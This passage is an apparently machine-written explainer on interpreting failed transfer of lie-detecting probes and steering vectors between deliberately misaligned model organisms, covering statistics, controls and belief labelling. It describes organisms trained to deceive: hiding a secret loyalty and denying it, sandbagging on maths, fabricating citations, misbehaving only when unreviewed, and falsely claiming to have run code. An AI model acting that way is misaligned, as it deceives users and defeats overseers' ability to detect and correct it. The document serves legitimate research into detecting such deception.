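# Interpreting Failed Transfer of Probes and Steering Vectors Between Misbehaving Language Models

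## Probes, steering vectors and what it means for one to transfer

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and some of its behaviour corresponds to directions in the space of those numbers. A probe is a classifier that uses the numbers to predict a property of the model's output, such as whether a statement is a lie. A steering vector is a list of the same length that a researcher adds to one of these lists to change what the model writes. Researchers usually find such a direction in one model, the source model. In a transfer test, they try it on another, the target model, to see whether it detects or controls the same misbehaviour there.

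Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out in *Did you lie?*, a study of lie detectors from the UK's AI Security Institute, that the field has no examples of highly capable misaligned systems, which may be the ones it cares about most. Researchers therefore build misbehaving models on purpose and test whether directions transfer between them. A direction that worked across several of these models would suggest that they share some internal machinery, and that lessons from them apply to a model that went wrong on its own. This evidence wouldn't be conclusive, because the models could also share quirks of how they were built. A direction that doesn't transfer is harder to interpret, because many things can go wrong in the test itself.

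### Activations and the residual stream

A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token. Every layer reads these vectors, computes something and adds the result back. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), lightly adapted, the vector at one token changes at layer $\ell$ like this:

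$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

The attention term brings in information from earlier tokens, while the feed-forward term works on each token separately. This running sum is called the residual stream, and its value at a particular layer and token is called an activation. An activation is a vector with $d$ entries, usually a few thousand.

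Each layer only adds to the sum passed to later layers, so a vector inserted at layer 14 stays in that sum unless a later layer happens to cancel it. Each activation belongs to a specific layer and token position. Strictly speaking, a "lying direction" is therefore a direction at a particular layer of a model, which researchers compute from activations at one token or averaged over several.

### Computing a direction

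A linear probe gives each activation $h$ a score, $s = w \cdot h + b$, where $w$ is the probe's direction, and flags the example if the score passes a threshold. Researchers fit $w$ and $b$ using activations recorded on labelled examples. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents that use software tools, trains a typical probe with logistic regression. This picks $w$ and $b$ so that $1/(1+e^{-s})$ is near 1 on deceptive examples and near 0 on honest ones, with a penalty on large weights. The probe scores every token the assistant wrote, and the highest score is used as the score for the whole transcript.

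A difference-in-means vector needs no fitting. One averages the activations for each class and subtracts:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\bar h_i^{\,\text{misaligned}} - \bar h_i^{\,\text{aligned}}\right)$$

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) use this form. They took 50 prompts, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer, and averaged the activations over the tokens of each answer (the bar in the formula). They then subtracted within each pair and averaged the differences over the pairs. They warn that the result may also encode differences in content or style.

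The two methods can give quite different directions from the same data. Suppose, in a made-up two-dimensional case, that misaligned answers average one unit higher on both axes, but position on the second axis also varies by ten units either way with answer length. The difference in means points halfway between the axes. A good probe gives the second axis almost no weight, because weighting both axes equally would make its score mostly noise. In general, the mean difference $\Delta\mu$ does not depend on the spread within each class. Fisher's discriminant, the classical best linear separator, corrects for that spread by using $w \propto \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$, where $\Sigma$ is the within-class covariance.

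Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how much this matters. In three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, they built a series of directions for truthfulness and for sentiment, ranging from a version of Fisher's discriminant to the plain mean difference. The best detector was never the best steering vector. For truthfulness, it moved the models' answers only 21–64% as much as the mean difference did when both had the same side effect on unrelated text. The gap was much smaller for sentiment. If a direction tuned for detection fails to steer a target model, the failure is therefore only weak evidence about the target.

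### Adding a direction and taking it out

Steering replaces the activation $h$ with $h + \alpha v$ while the model runs. The experimenter chooses the strength $\alpha$, the layer and the tokens. A strength chosen for one model does not automatically suit another. Sadeghi and Becker scaled the added vector to the activation's norm, but still used a tenth of the strength in Gemma that they used in LLaMA and Qwen.

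Ablation removes a direction. With $r$ the direction scaled to length 1, the new activation is

$$h' = h - (h \cdot r)\,r$$

which leaves nothing along $r$ and everything at right angles to it untouched. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, apply this at every layer, though they steer at only one. The difference makes sense, since a later layer could write the component straight back in. Adding a vector tests whether the direction is enough to bring a behaviour on, and ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on it. A direction can pass either test and fail the other.

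### Model organisms and LoRA

A model organism is a model that researchers train to show a known misbehaviour so they can study it, much as biologists breed fruit flies. The training is usually fine-tuning, a short second round of training on a small dataset.

Haseeb and Tahir made a misaligned model by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on harmful medical advice. They then asked it 168 non-medical questions, eight times each, and a second model classified 26.8% of the answers as both misaligned and coherent. Broad misbehaviour that results from training on narrow bad data is called emergent misalignment.

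Another kind of model organism conceals its own behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models with hidden behaviours, including a secret geopolitical loyalty. After training in each behaviour, they provoked the model into confessing, rewrote the transcripts to remove the confessions, and trained the model on the rewritten versions. The model with the secret loyalty, for example, acts on it but denies it when asked.

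Both teams used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced as a cheap way of fine-tuning. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a small correction beside it, so that the layer computes

$$W_0x + BAx$$

$B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows. The rank $r$ is small, at 32 for the medical organism and 64 for the *AuditBench* models. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, using rank 32 means training about 1.6% as many numbers as the full matrix contains. $B$ starts at zero, so the organism is identical to its base model when training starts.

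This matters for transfer because two organisms from one base share all the frozen weights, so entry 1,207 of the activation at layer 23 means roughly the same thing in both. How closely the meanings match has to be measured, because a low rank limits the number of directions in which a matrix can change but not the size of the change. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) offers partial support for a close match. They subtracted a base model's activations from those of its LoRA fine-tune on insecure code and averaged the differences. They then added three times that average to the base model's activations, without any mapping between the two models, and got coherent harmful answers in all 16 categories of request they tested. The support is partial because earlier work they cite found that even random vectors can weaken a model's refusals.

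Activations from models with different bases may have different numbers of entries, and entry 1,207 in one model does not correspond to entry 1,207 in the other. This is true even of small and large models in the same family, which is why *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on models that call tools, does not copy directions between them.

### Three operations under one name

Researchers use "transfer" for at least three procedures, and a failure means something different in each.

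The simplest kind of transfer is copying the vector unchanged from one fine-tune to another of the same base model. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, did this with two versions of Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct. The target, trained on bad medical advice, gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Ablating its own direction cut that rate to 1.30%, while ablating a direction from the version trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28%.

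Copying a direction involves no map between models, so a bad map cannot explain a failure, but many other things can. The two organisms may misbehave through different mechanisms. The direction may have picked up a spurious correlate, a feature such as topic or format that accompanied the misbehaviour in the source data (here, perhaps, the fact that the text was code). Fine-tuning may have shifted the coordinates further than expected, or the experimenter may have chosen the wrong layer, token or strength. The target may also lack the property. In the Olmo experiment, the target clearly did misbehave and its own direction worked at the same layer, which makes a few of these explanations unlikely.

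When the base models differ, the direction has to go through a cross-model map. One shows both models the same ordinary texts, records the activations and fits a linear function, $h_B \approx M_{A\to B}\,h_A + c$. A steering vector is a difference between two activations, so the constant cancels and the vector becomes $M_{A\to B}\,v$. A probe has to travel the other way. It expects activations of model A, and in the target there are only activations of B, so one uses the reverse map to translate B's activations into A's coordinates and scores them there:

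$$w_A \cdot h_A \approx w_A \cdot (M_{B\to A}\,h_B + c') = (M_{B\to A}^{\top}w_A)\cdot h_B + \text{constant}$$

The probe to use in B is therefore $M_{B\to A}^{\top}w_A$. It is easy to swap the two rules by mistake, and doing so can ruin a test by itself. The leftover constant shifts every score by the same amount, so a threshold from the source model will be off unless one includes the constant.

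Sadeghi and Becker applied both rules to every ordered pair of their three models. They compared each carried direction with a native one, computed in the target itself, which serves as the practical ceiling. For probes, they measured how much of the native probe's above-chance performance the carried probe kept. If the native probe scores 0.96 and the carried one 0.89, where 0.5 is chance, the share is 0.39/0.46, or 85%. Carried probes kept 81–91%. Carried steering vectors kept 44–93% of the native effect, usually less than the probe for the same pair. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) had already reported similarly uneven results for vectors that switch the language of a reply, which transferred well between two Gemma models for some languages and poorly for others. None of these concepts is a misbehaviour, so the results show how well maps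 can work in favourable conditions. When transfer through a map fails, every explanation that applies to copying is still possible, but the map itself may also be at fault, because it may fit everyday text well and still lose the direction being transferred.

The last procedure repeats the recipe inside the target, collecting activations there and computing a new vector instead of moving one from the source. Haseeb and Tahir did this in three organisms, which they had trained on bad medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. Steering each with its own vector raised misaligned answers from 12 to 17 out of 20, from 7 to 10 out of 20, and from 30 to 48 out of 80. Only the procedure and the example texts carry over between the models, so a bad map or mismatched coordinates can't explain a failure. The remaining explanations are that the target lacks the property, the layer or token suited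 only the source, the example texts don't fit the target (the medical organism wrote all the answers in Haseeb and Tahir's experiment), or no single direction captures the misbehaviour. Success is also weaker evidence of a shared direction, because the recipe can work in two models and yield unrelated vectors. To show that the direction is shared, one still has to compare the vectors or swap them.

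### The measures

The most common measure for probes is AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Chance level is 0.5. AUROC does not use a threshold, so the constant shift described above does not change it. A value far below 0.5 means that the direction separates the classes, but with the sign reversed.

Balanced accuracy depends on a threshold. It is the average of two rates, the share of positives that the probe flags and the share of negatives that it doesn't flag. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports both rates alongside the average, which is useful because a probe can collapse and put almost every item in one class. Balanced accuracy is then near 0.5, even if the probe's scores rank every positive above every negative.

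People who want to run a probe as an alarm care more about recall at a fixed false-positive rate: the share of real cases it catches when the threshold allows, say, 1% false alarms. The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* has an AUROC of 0.979, which sounds close to solved. At 1% false alarms it caught 7 of 37 deceptive transcripts, at 2% it caught 21, and at 5% all of them. (The benchmark counts false alarms per turn of conversation and catches per transcript. The probe also reads a second model that replays the transcripts, rather than the model that wrote them.)

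Steering experiments measure the misbehaviour rate with the vector minus the rate without it, usually counting only coherent answers so that gibberish isn't mistaken for success. This average can hide large differences between individual answers. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) steered Llama2-7B on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about behaviour and personality. The average effect was in the intended direction, but about a third of the individual answers moved in the opposite direction.

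Cosine similarity compares two directions without applying either to a model, and it makes sense only where the models share coordinates. It is $u \cdot v$ divided by the product of the two lengths. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 opposite directions. In high dimensions, nearly all pairs of random vectors are close to perpendicular, with a typical cosine size of $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.014 for 5,000 dimensions. This baseline is too low for real models, so a value of 0.1 can look more meaningful than it is. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compared the internal shifts of three misaligned organisms using an index of how far they point the same way. The organisms scored 0.90, while random adapters built to match them scored 0.11, about eight times the chance value of 0.014. Low values can also mislead. When Braun and colleagues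 computed vectors for one behaviour in one model from the same samples, varying only the prompt format, the cosines ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Two organisms whose directions have a cosine of 0.1 may differ in mechanism, or their makers may have used different prompt formats.

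## What a failed transfer shows on its own

A transferred direction normally works only if six conditions hold. The source and target models must misbehave through a shared mechanism. The target must have the property in question. The direction must track that property rather than something that accompanied it in the source data. The models' coordinates must match, or the map between them must preserve the direction. The layer and token positions must suit the target. The probe must have a workable threshold, or the steering vector a workable strength.

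When a transfer fails, at least one of these conditions is false, but the failure alone does not show which. This is an example of the Duhem–Quine problem. Pierre Duhem argued that no experiment in physics tests a hypothesis in isolation, because every prediction also relies on assumptions about the instruments and surroundings. W. V. O. Quine later extended the argument to all knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates the problem with the orbits of Uranus and Mercury. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's mechanics predicted, astronomers kept the mechanics and dropped the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to Neptune in 1846. They also proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan does not exist, and the orbit was explained only after Einstein replaced Newton's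 theory.

One failed transfer does not by itself show that two models misbehave differently. That conclusion may be right, but it needs evidence that the other five conditions held. It also matters which operation failed. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, a paper on standards of evidence in misalignment research, that failed steering weakens the claim that a feature causes a behaviour but does not refute the feature's usefulness for detection.

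### How far one failure should shift a belief

Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift. The numbers in this example are illustrative and come from no experiment. Suppose a researcher starts out 60% confident that two models share a mechanism, and each of the other five conditions holds with probability 0.9, independently of the rest. If the mechanism is shared, the transfer works whenever all five hold, so it fails with probability

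$$1-0.9^5\approx 0.41$$

If the mechanisms differ, it fails with probability 0.95, which leaves a small chance that the direction works for some other reason. After one failure, the probability of a shared mechanism is

$$\frac{0.6\times 0.41}{0.6\times 0.41+0.4\times 0.95}\approx 0.39$$

The drop from 60% to 39% is real but hardly enough to count as a finding. The same failure also raises the probability that at least one of the five other conditions was false, from 41% to 64%.

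Suppose the researcher first runs control experiments that raise the probability of each of the five conditions to 0.99. A shared mechanism would then produce a failure only 5% of the time, so the same failed transfer lowers the probability of a shared mechanism from 60% to about 7%. A failure is now 19 times as likely under different mechanisms as under a shared one, compared with 2.3 times without the controls. If the researcher skips one control and that condition stays at 0.9, the probability of a shared mechanism falls only to 18%.

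Dorling's *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (1982) uses this kind of arithmetic to explain why astronomers kept trusting Newton's theory when the Moon seemed to speed up more than the theory allowed. The prediction relied on the auxiliary assumption that tidal friction and similar effects weren't changing the Earth's rotation enough to matter. If the theory starts with a probability of 0.9 and the auxiliary with 0.6, the failed prediction lowers the theory only to 0.897. If the auxiliary starts at 0.99, the theory falls to 0.75. In both cases the failure counts mostly against the auxiliary, because hardly any rival theory (Dorling's guess is 2% of them, weighted by plausibility) would have predicted the Moon's motion either. A failed transfer counts more heavily against a shared mechanism than the Moon's motion did against Newton's theory, because the rival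 hypothesis predicts failure almost every time.

The five conditions are unlikely to be independent. If each has a 0.9 chance of holding, the chance that all five hold ranges from 0.5, if they never fail together, to 0.9, if they always do. The answer after one failure then ranges from 44% to 14%. With each at 0.99, the range is only 7% to 2%. Faults probably cluster, since a wrongly formatted prompt can spoil both the token position and the threshold, and clustering pushes the answer towards the lower end. But clustering also makes the controls less convincing. If one unnoticed bug affects all five control experiments, five passes are little more evidence than one. Repeating the failed transfer with the same prompts, layer and map also adds almost no evidence, because any fault in the first run will recur.

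The conditions can also depend on whether the models share a mechanism. Heavy fine-tuning, for example, might change both the mechanism behind a model's misbehavior and the model's internal coordinates. The conditions would then hold more often when the mechanism is shared, so a failed transfer would be stronger evidence against a shared mechanism than the example suggests.

### Telling a null from an imprecise estimate

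So far "failure" has been a plain yes or no. In a real steering experiment it is an estimate, and often a rough one. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of its responses, and the researcher collects 200 responses with the transferred vector and 200 without it. The 95% interval on the difference between the two rates is about plus or minus

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.2\times 0.8}{200}+\frac{0.2\times 0.8}{200}}\approx 0.078$$

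or 8 percentage points. A measured difference of zero is therefore compatible with a vector that cuts misbehaviour from 20% to 13%. If the target's own vector does exactly that, the experiment cannot distinguish a perfect transfer from no transfer at all.

To claim that there is no effect, the researcher needs an equivalence margin, which is a range of effects judged too small to matter before the experiment begins. The result supports "no effect" only if the whole confidence interval lies inside this margin. If the margin is ±5 points, an interval of ±8 points is too wide to fit. About 500 responses per arm would make the interval narrow enough if the measured difference were exactly zero, but a nonzero difference would require more.

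It makes sense to set the margin as a share of the native direction's effect. Sadeghi and Becker did something similar in their transfer tests, deciding in advance that keeping at least 80% of the native effect would count as strong sharing and keeping less than 50% as weak. Nine of their twelve cases were inconclusive, mostly because the steering share fell between those thresholds. They classified cases by the point estimates alone, and requiring the whole interval to clear a threshold could only have reduced the number of clear verdicts.

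*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports a null result well. One of its experiments tested whether an edit could remove a model's misaligned disposition while sparing its ability to portray a bad character. The standardised difference was −0.23, with an interval that included zero. When the analysis treated each prompt as one unit, the interval extended beyond the equivalence margin, and the smallest effect the test could reliably detect also exceeded the margin. The paper therefore reports a failure to reject the null hypothesis and puts no bound on the effect's size.

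Treating each prompt as one unit matters because 200 responses are rarely 200 independent observations. Suppose they are 25 responses to each of 8 prompts. A misaligned model may give bad answers to some prompts nearly half the time and to others never, as the organism in that paper did, so a vector that suppresses misbehaviour can have a much larger effect on some prompts than on others. If the true effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 20 points, the interval on the average effect widens from ±8 to about ±16. Even with unlimited responses to the same 8 prompts, it would stay near ±14. Gupta and colleagues note that many studies of emergent misalignment use about 50 prompts, and some fewer than 10.

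Researchers usually correct this by resampling prompts. They draw prompts at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and keep all the steered and unsteered responses to each one. They then recompute the difference, repeat the process at least a thousand times, and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. With very few prompts, even this interval tends to be too narrow, so it is better to add prompts.

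The same problem can arise when a study tests many pairs of models. In *The Score Is Not the Structure*, Rahbar (2026) computed a direction for grammatical agreement in each of 17 languages within one model, steered every language with every other language's direction, and tested whether steering helped less when the languages were less alike. The trend had a p-value of 0.0006 when the 272 ordered pairs were counted as independent, but 0.155 when the languages were the units. The 30 ordered pairs from six model organisms are likewise not independent, because they share the same six organisms.

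A steering effect also needs a baseline, because pushing a model hard in any direction changes what it writes. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards answering "I don't know". On questions that the models had got wrong and were unsure about, the models' own vectors raised such answers by 44, 30 and 18 points. Random directions with the same side effect on unrelated text raised them by 7, 9 and 1 points. An 8-point rise from another model's vector in either of the first two models would therefore show almost no transfer. A single random direction can have an unusual effect, so Rahbar averaged over twenty.

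Random directions are a fairly weak control, though. In a space of several thousand dimensions, a random direction usually overlaps little with what the model is using, so removing it has little effect. The persona paper acknowledges this limitation in its own control, which matched the number of dimensions removed but not how much of the activations lay along them. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared a vector for a particular word task with other vectors of equal length. In a Llama model, the task's own vector had an effect of 0.82 on a normalised scale, and none of the four alternatives exceeded 0.09. In a Qwen model, the task's own vector scored 0.54 and a random one 0.18, but three other structured vectors scored higher, between 0.61 and 0.67. A successful transfer does not prove a shared mechanism either, because steering strongly along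 a different meaningful direction can sometimes produce the same behaviour.

### Four forms of failure

A failed transfer can take several forms, and the form narrows the search for a cause. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) took vectors that improve mathematical reasoning and transferred them between closely related models. It scored the results on a scale where 0 is the target model's performance with no vector and 1 is its performance with its own vector. On this scale, a transfer with no effect scores about 0, a partial effect scores between 0 and 1, and a reversed effect scores below 0. Transfer can also work much better in one direction than the other, so finding one-way transfer requires testing both.

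Finding no effect is the least informative result, because a failure of any of the six conditions can cause it. The target may also barely respond to any vector for the behaviour, including its own, which is easy to overlook. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) steered models to acknowledge in their written reasoning that the prompt contained a planted hint. They moved vectors between types of hint and between sets of questions, always within one model. In the smallest model, Gemma-3 4B, even vectors made for the exact test setting had almost no effect, so there was little to transfer. In Gemma-3 12B, vectors made for the test setting raised acknowledgements by 26 points on one set of questions and by 6 on another. Vectors made for other types of hint or sets of questions tended to have about the same effect as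 those made for the test setting.

The direction may also have failed in the source. Rahbar's probes for Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic, four of the 17 languages, were at or below chance in their own language, so their failure in other languages shows nothing about what the languages share. A steering vector that fails in the source can still work elsewhere. In Qwen-3.5 9B, Nguyen and colleagues found that vectors from two sets of questions where steering had no effect still worked on a third. But if a vector fails in both places, the second failure can't be interpreted.

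A partial effect that clearly beats the baseline shows that something carried over, but its size doesn't show how much of the mechanism is shared. An effect 40% as large as the native one could come from a weak dose, a lossy map, or a direction that captures only one of several routes to the misbehaviour. The persona paper took a small set of directions from a model before any misalignment training and removed them from a misaligned fine-tune as it answered. This eliminated 36% of the misalignment (interval 17% to 52%), while removing random directions had no such effect. The paper leaves open whether the remaining misalignment came from other routes or from a removal method that was too weak.

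The size of a partial effect also depends on the scale used to measure it. Sadeghi and Becker's transferred probes kept 81–91% of AUROC, but AUROC cannot exceed 1, so it compresses differences between good probes. When they instead measured the gap between the two classes in standard deviations, the same probes kept only 65–79% of it.

A shared mechanism can't by itself explain one-way transfer, because if A shares a mechanism with B, then B shares it with A. One source direction may be cleaner, one target may be easier to steer, or the map may fit better one way than the other. One model's misbehaviour may also include the other's mechanism plus something extra. The asymmetry can even depend on the operation. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* found that probes transferred better one way and steering vectors the other. In Sadeghi and Becker's study, only two cases reached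 the 80% mark for both probing and steering. Both were transfers of sentiment into Qwen, one from LLaMA and one from Gemma, and neither reverse transfer passed. The asymmetry seems to have more to do with Qwen as a target than with any pair of models, though two cases are very few.

A reversed effect, such as the rise in misalignment that Li and colleagues saw after ablating another organism's direction, at least shows that the direction interacts with something relevant. If the coordinates were scrambled, the effect should be near zero, with no consistent sign. Reversals also happen inside a single model, so a reversal after transfer does not by itself show that the two models use the direction in opposite ways. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, computed difference-in-means vectors from the outputs of attention heads, the parallel units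 that make up a layer's attention step. Some of these vectors detected a concept very well but suppressed it when added. The pattern appeared across three models and five concepts, and it held on average over the test questions. When such a vector was added, later heads that also track the concept shifted as though the concept were absent. The researchers used this shift to decide which vectors to flip, and flipping them improved a standard steering method in 27 of 30 experiments.

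The type of intervention can also reverse an effect. The persona paper cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering a model away from a misaligned persona during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. They attribute the increase to the training compensating for the constant steering. In other experiments, removing the direction by projection during fine-tuning had lowered misalignment. Before attributing a reversal to a difference between the source and target models, a researcher should therefore apply the same intervention to each model, using a direction found in that model, and check the sign of the effect.

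## Check that the target model has the property being tested for

A transfer test needs two positive controls, which should succeed if the test setup works. The source control tests the direction on held-out examples in the model it came from. The native control fits a new direction in the target model and tests it on the same examples as the transferred one. If the source control fails, there was probably nothing to transfer. If the native control fails, the problem isn't specific to transfer and lies in the target, the labels or the method for computing directions. A failed transfer points to the step between the models only if both controls succeed.

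A direction can be fitted in the target model itself but on examples that differ from the behaviour being tested. Cooney and colleagues fitted their detectors separately in each organism using prompted lies, then tested them on lies that came from fine-tuning. Mismatched coordinates can't explain a bad result there, but fitting the detectors on the wrong kind of lie can. To separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of the behaviour itself, they took a behaviour they had trained into some organisms (secretly assuming the user's gender and denying it) and put it in the system prompt of the untrained base model instead. Two detectors had a balanced accuracy of about 0.5 even on this prompted version, so fine-tuning can't be the whole reason they failed. A third, which reads activations as the model answers "did you lie?", scored 0.85 on the prompted version but did worse on the fine-tuned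 organisms, so fine-tuning seems to be the cause of its drop.

### Measuring how much survives

The obvious measure of transfer is retention, the transferred direction's score divided by the native one's. With AUROC this flatters bad results, since a coin flip scores 0.5. The chance-corrected form, which is the share that Sadeghi and Becker reported, subtracts 0.5 from both:

$$\text{retention}=\frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{transferred}}-0.5}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{native}}-0.5}$$

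Some made-up scores show the difference.

| Native AUROC | Transferred AUROC | Uncorrected | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 78% | 50% |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 56% | 0% |
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 33% | −50% |
| 0.56 | 0.54 | 96% | 67% |

The 67% retention in the last row is misleading because the native probe barely works. An error of 0.03 in the transferred score could put retention anywhere from 17% to 117%. When the native score is that close to chance, it is better to report that the native control failed than to compute a ratio.

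*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) includes an example of this. It tests probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct, moving them between question sets within one model and measuring their accuracy above a baseline of always guessing the more common class. Llama's probe kept 15.2 of its 18.9 points, while retention was −54% in Gemma and −14% in Qwen. The two negative figures reflect different problems. Only Gemma's is much evidence about transfer, because its probe worked on its own question sets and then dropped sharply on one of the new ones, whereas Qwen's barely beat the baseline to begin with.

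When the native probe is very good, it helps to compare gaps in standard deviations instead. The conversion is $d'=\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. For a native AUROC of 0.96 and a transferred AUROC of 0.89, this lowers retention from 85% to 70%. Steering effects need no correction for chance because a vector that does nothing scores zero, but they still need the random-direction baseline.

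### Finding out whether the target misbehaves at all

When the native control fails, the simplest explanation is that the target model doesn't have the behaviour. A researcher can usually check this by prompting the model and counting how often the behaviour appears. This may not work if the behaviour has an unknown trigger, because without the trigger the model can look as if it doesn't have the behaviour.

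Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, describe a test that doesn't need the trigger. They fine-tune a copy of the model on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, but update only a small random share of the trainable weights. A model that already has the behaviour, even if hidden, should learn it faster than one that doesn't. Because some behaviours are harder to teach than others, they divide the resulting behaviour score by the score after training all the weights. They then compare this ratio with that of a control model or a control behaviour.

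They tried this on five model organisms made from Qwen3-8B, each with a flaw such as sycophancy that appeared only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the responses. Ten prompting attacks elicited the flaws no more often than in control models that lacked them. Training 5% of the weights distinguished all five organisms from their controls. The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had deliberately trained into Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code that it never ran. With 5% of the adapter's weights trained, this behaviour reached 64% of its full-training level, while angry outbursts and recommendations of hard drugs stayed at zero.

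The share of weights trained matters, because the model learns nothing if too few are trained, and the control also learns the behaviour if all of them are. Kane and colleagues also found that even the organism built to leave tasks half done struggled to relearn that behaviour in a comparison across all five. A positive result is therefore more informative than a negative one, but it only establishes a tendency to behave in some way, which isn't enough to show lying.

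### False statements that aren't lies

Many of the probes people want to transfer are lie detectors. Cooney and colleagues define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false in the context where it makes it. A model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green might be lying, might have come to believe the claim, or might have learned to produce it as a reflex, without internally representing the claim as false. A good lie detector should respond only in the first case, even though the text is the same in all three.

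If a researcher labels all of these statements as lies, the detector's correct silences count as misses. Suppose a share $q$ of the supposed lies aren't lies and look just like honest statements to the detector. A perfect detector then has an AUROC of about

$$1-\frac{q}{2}$$

so if half the labels are wrong, the best possible score is 0.75. A transferred probe could work exactly as intended and still seem to have lost half its signal. The native control doesn't always catch this either. A native probe fitted on the same bad labels may learn to recognise the topic of the trained false statements, score very well, and set a ceiling that no honest lie detector could reach.

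The labels therefore need their own evidence. Cooney and colleagues sort this evidence into three kinds: what the model says or does elsewhere, what other tools find in its activations, and how the belief got into the model. Each kind can mislead. A researcher who writes the start of the model's answer may plant the belief they are looking for if those words contain part of the secret. Further training to undo a model organism's concealment can also plant the belief if the new training data mention the secret.

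In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) used models' behaviour to identify deception. They asked models multiple-choice questions and kept a question only if ten answers out of ten agreed. They then added a note that the answer key marked a particular letter. If the model argued for a different letter than before, without mentioning the key in its visible answer, they counted the answer as deceptive. This method establishes what the model believed before the note, but it is somewhat weaker evidence of what the model believed afterwards, since an answer key is also a reason to change one's mind.

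No method fully avoids circularity, because showing that a model secretly believes something is itself a kind of lie detection. If a model organism's beliefs have been verified, someone could already detect its lies in at least one setting, so it may be an easier target for lie detection than a model that started misbehaving on its own.

### Thirteen organisms with checked beliefs

Cooney and colleagues built their organisms with this problem in mind. They started from two reasoning models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, which write out a chain of thought before answering. They wrote a system prompt for each of seven hidden behaviours. For example, one organism fabricates citations on AI safety questions, and another deliberately gets English-language maths questions wrong. Each is supposed to deny its behaviour when asked but acknowledge it in its private reasoning.

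For each behaviour, Claude 4.7 Opus wrote about 2,000 questions, including borderline ones where the behaviour should not appear. The base model answered these and ordinary trivia questions with the system prompt in place, and GPT-5.5 lightly edited the answers for consistency. The researchers then removed the system prompt and fine-tuned the base model on the edited transcripts, including the reasoning, so that it would behave as if the prompt were still there. Seven behaviours on two base models would make 14 organisms, but one didn't lie consistently enough to use, which left 13.

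The researchers mainly used the chain of thought to check for belief, and threw out any denial whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. But they had trained the organisms on that kind of reasoning, so a model might recite it without the belief affecting its answers. They also wrote questions unlike the training data, where the belief matters but isn't asked about. In one, the organism that believes the user is female has to translate a diary-like passage into French, where a past participle must agree with the speaker's gender. Another is a hedge-fund interview puzzle with a maths problem hidden in it.

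The gender organisms acted on the assumed gender in 60% of cases with Qwen 3.5 and 78% with Qwen 3.6. One shouldn't expect 100%, because a model can often answer a question acceptably without using its belief about the user's gender. An earlier organism that was supposed to think the user was female assumed a man 23% of the time. The maths sandbaggers reasoned about underperforming on 94% of the held-out maths questions. These results are relatively good, but they cover only three of the seven behaviours. The evidence for the other four is the chain of thought.

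There is generally less evidence about what older model organisms believe. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families with public weights and found none with enough evidence to support confident claims about belief. For three of the families, including *AuditBench*, the makers had checked only that the model behaved as intended. Taylor and colleagues (2025), who made one of the three, wrote that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging." For another three, the makers had kept the secret or the exact trigger out of the training data, but the models could still have learned only a pattern of inputs and outputs. The strongest evidence was for an earlier set of gender organisms, which their makers had tested on prompts where gender mattered only implicitly.

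The problem can also start with the base model. Many of these organisms are built from Llama 3.3 70B, which sometimes confesses to behaviours it was never trained to have. On questions about four of the *AuditBench* behaviours, the ordinary version falsely confessed 17.5–20% of the time, compared with 0–2.5% for the two Qwen models. If a model's self-reports are this unreliable before it is trained to misbehave, its later denials may not be lies, which could explain why a lie detector fails on them.

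### One denial, true or false

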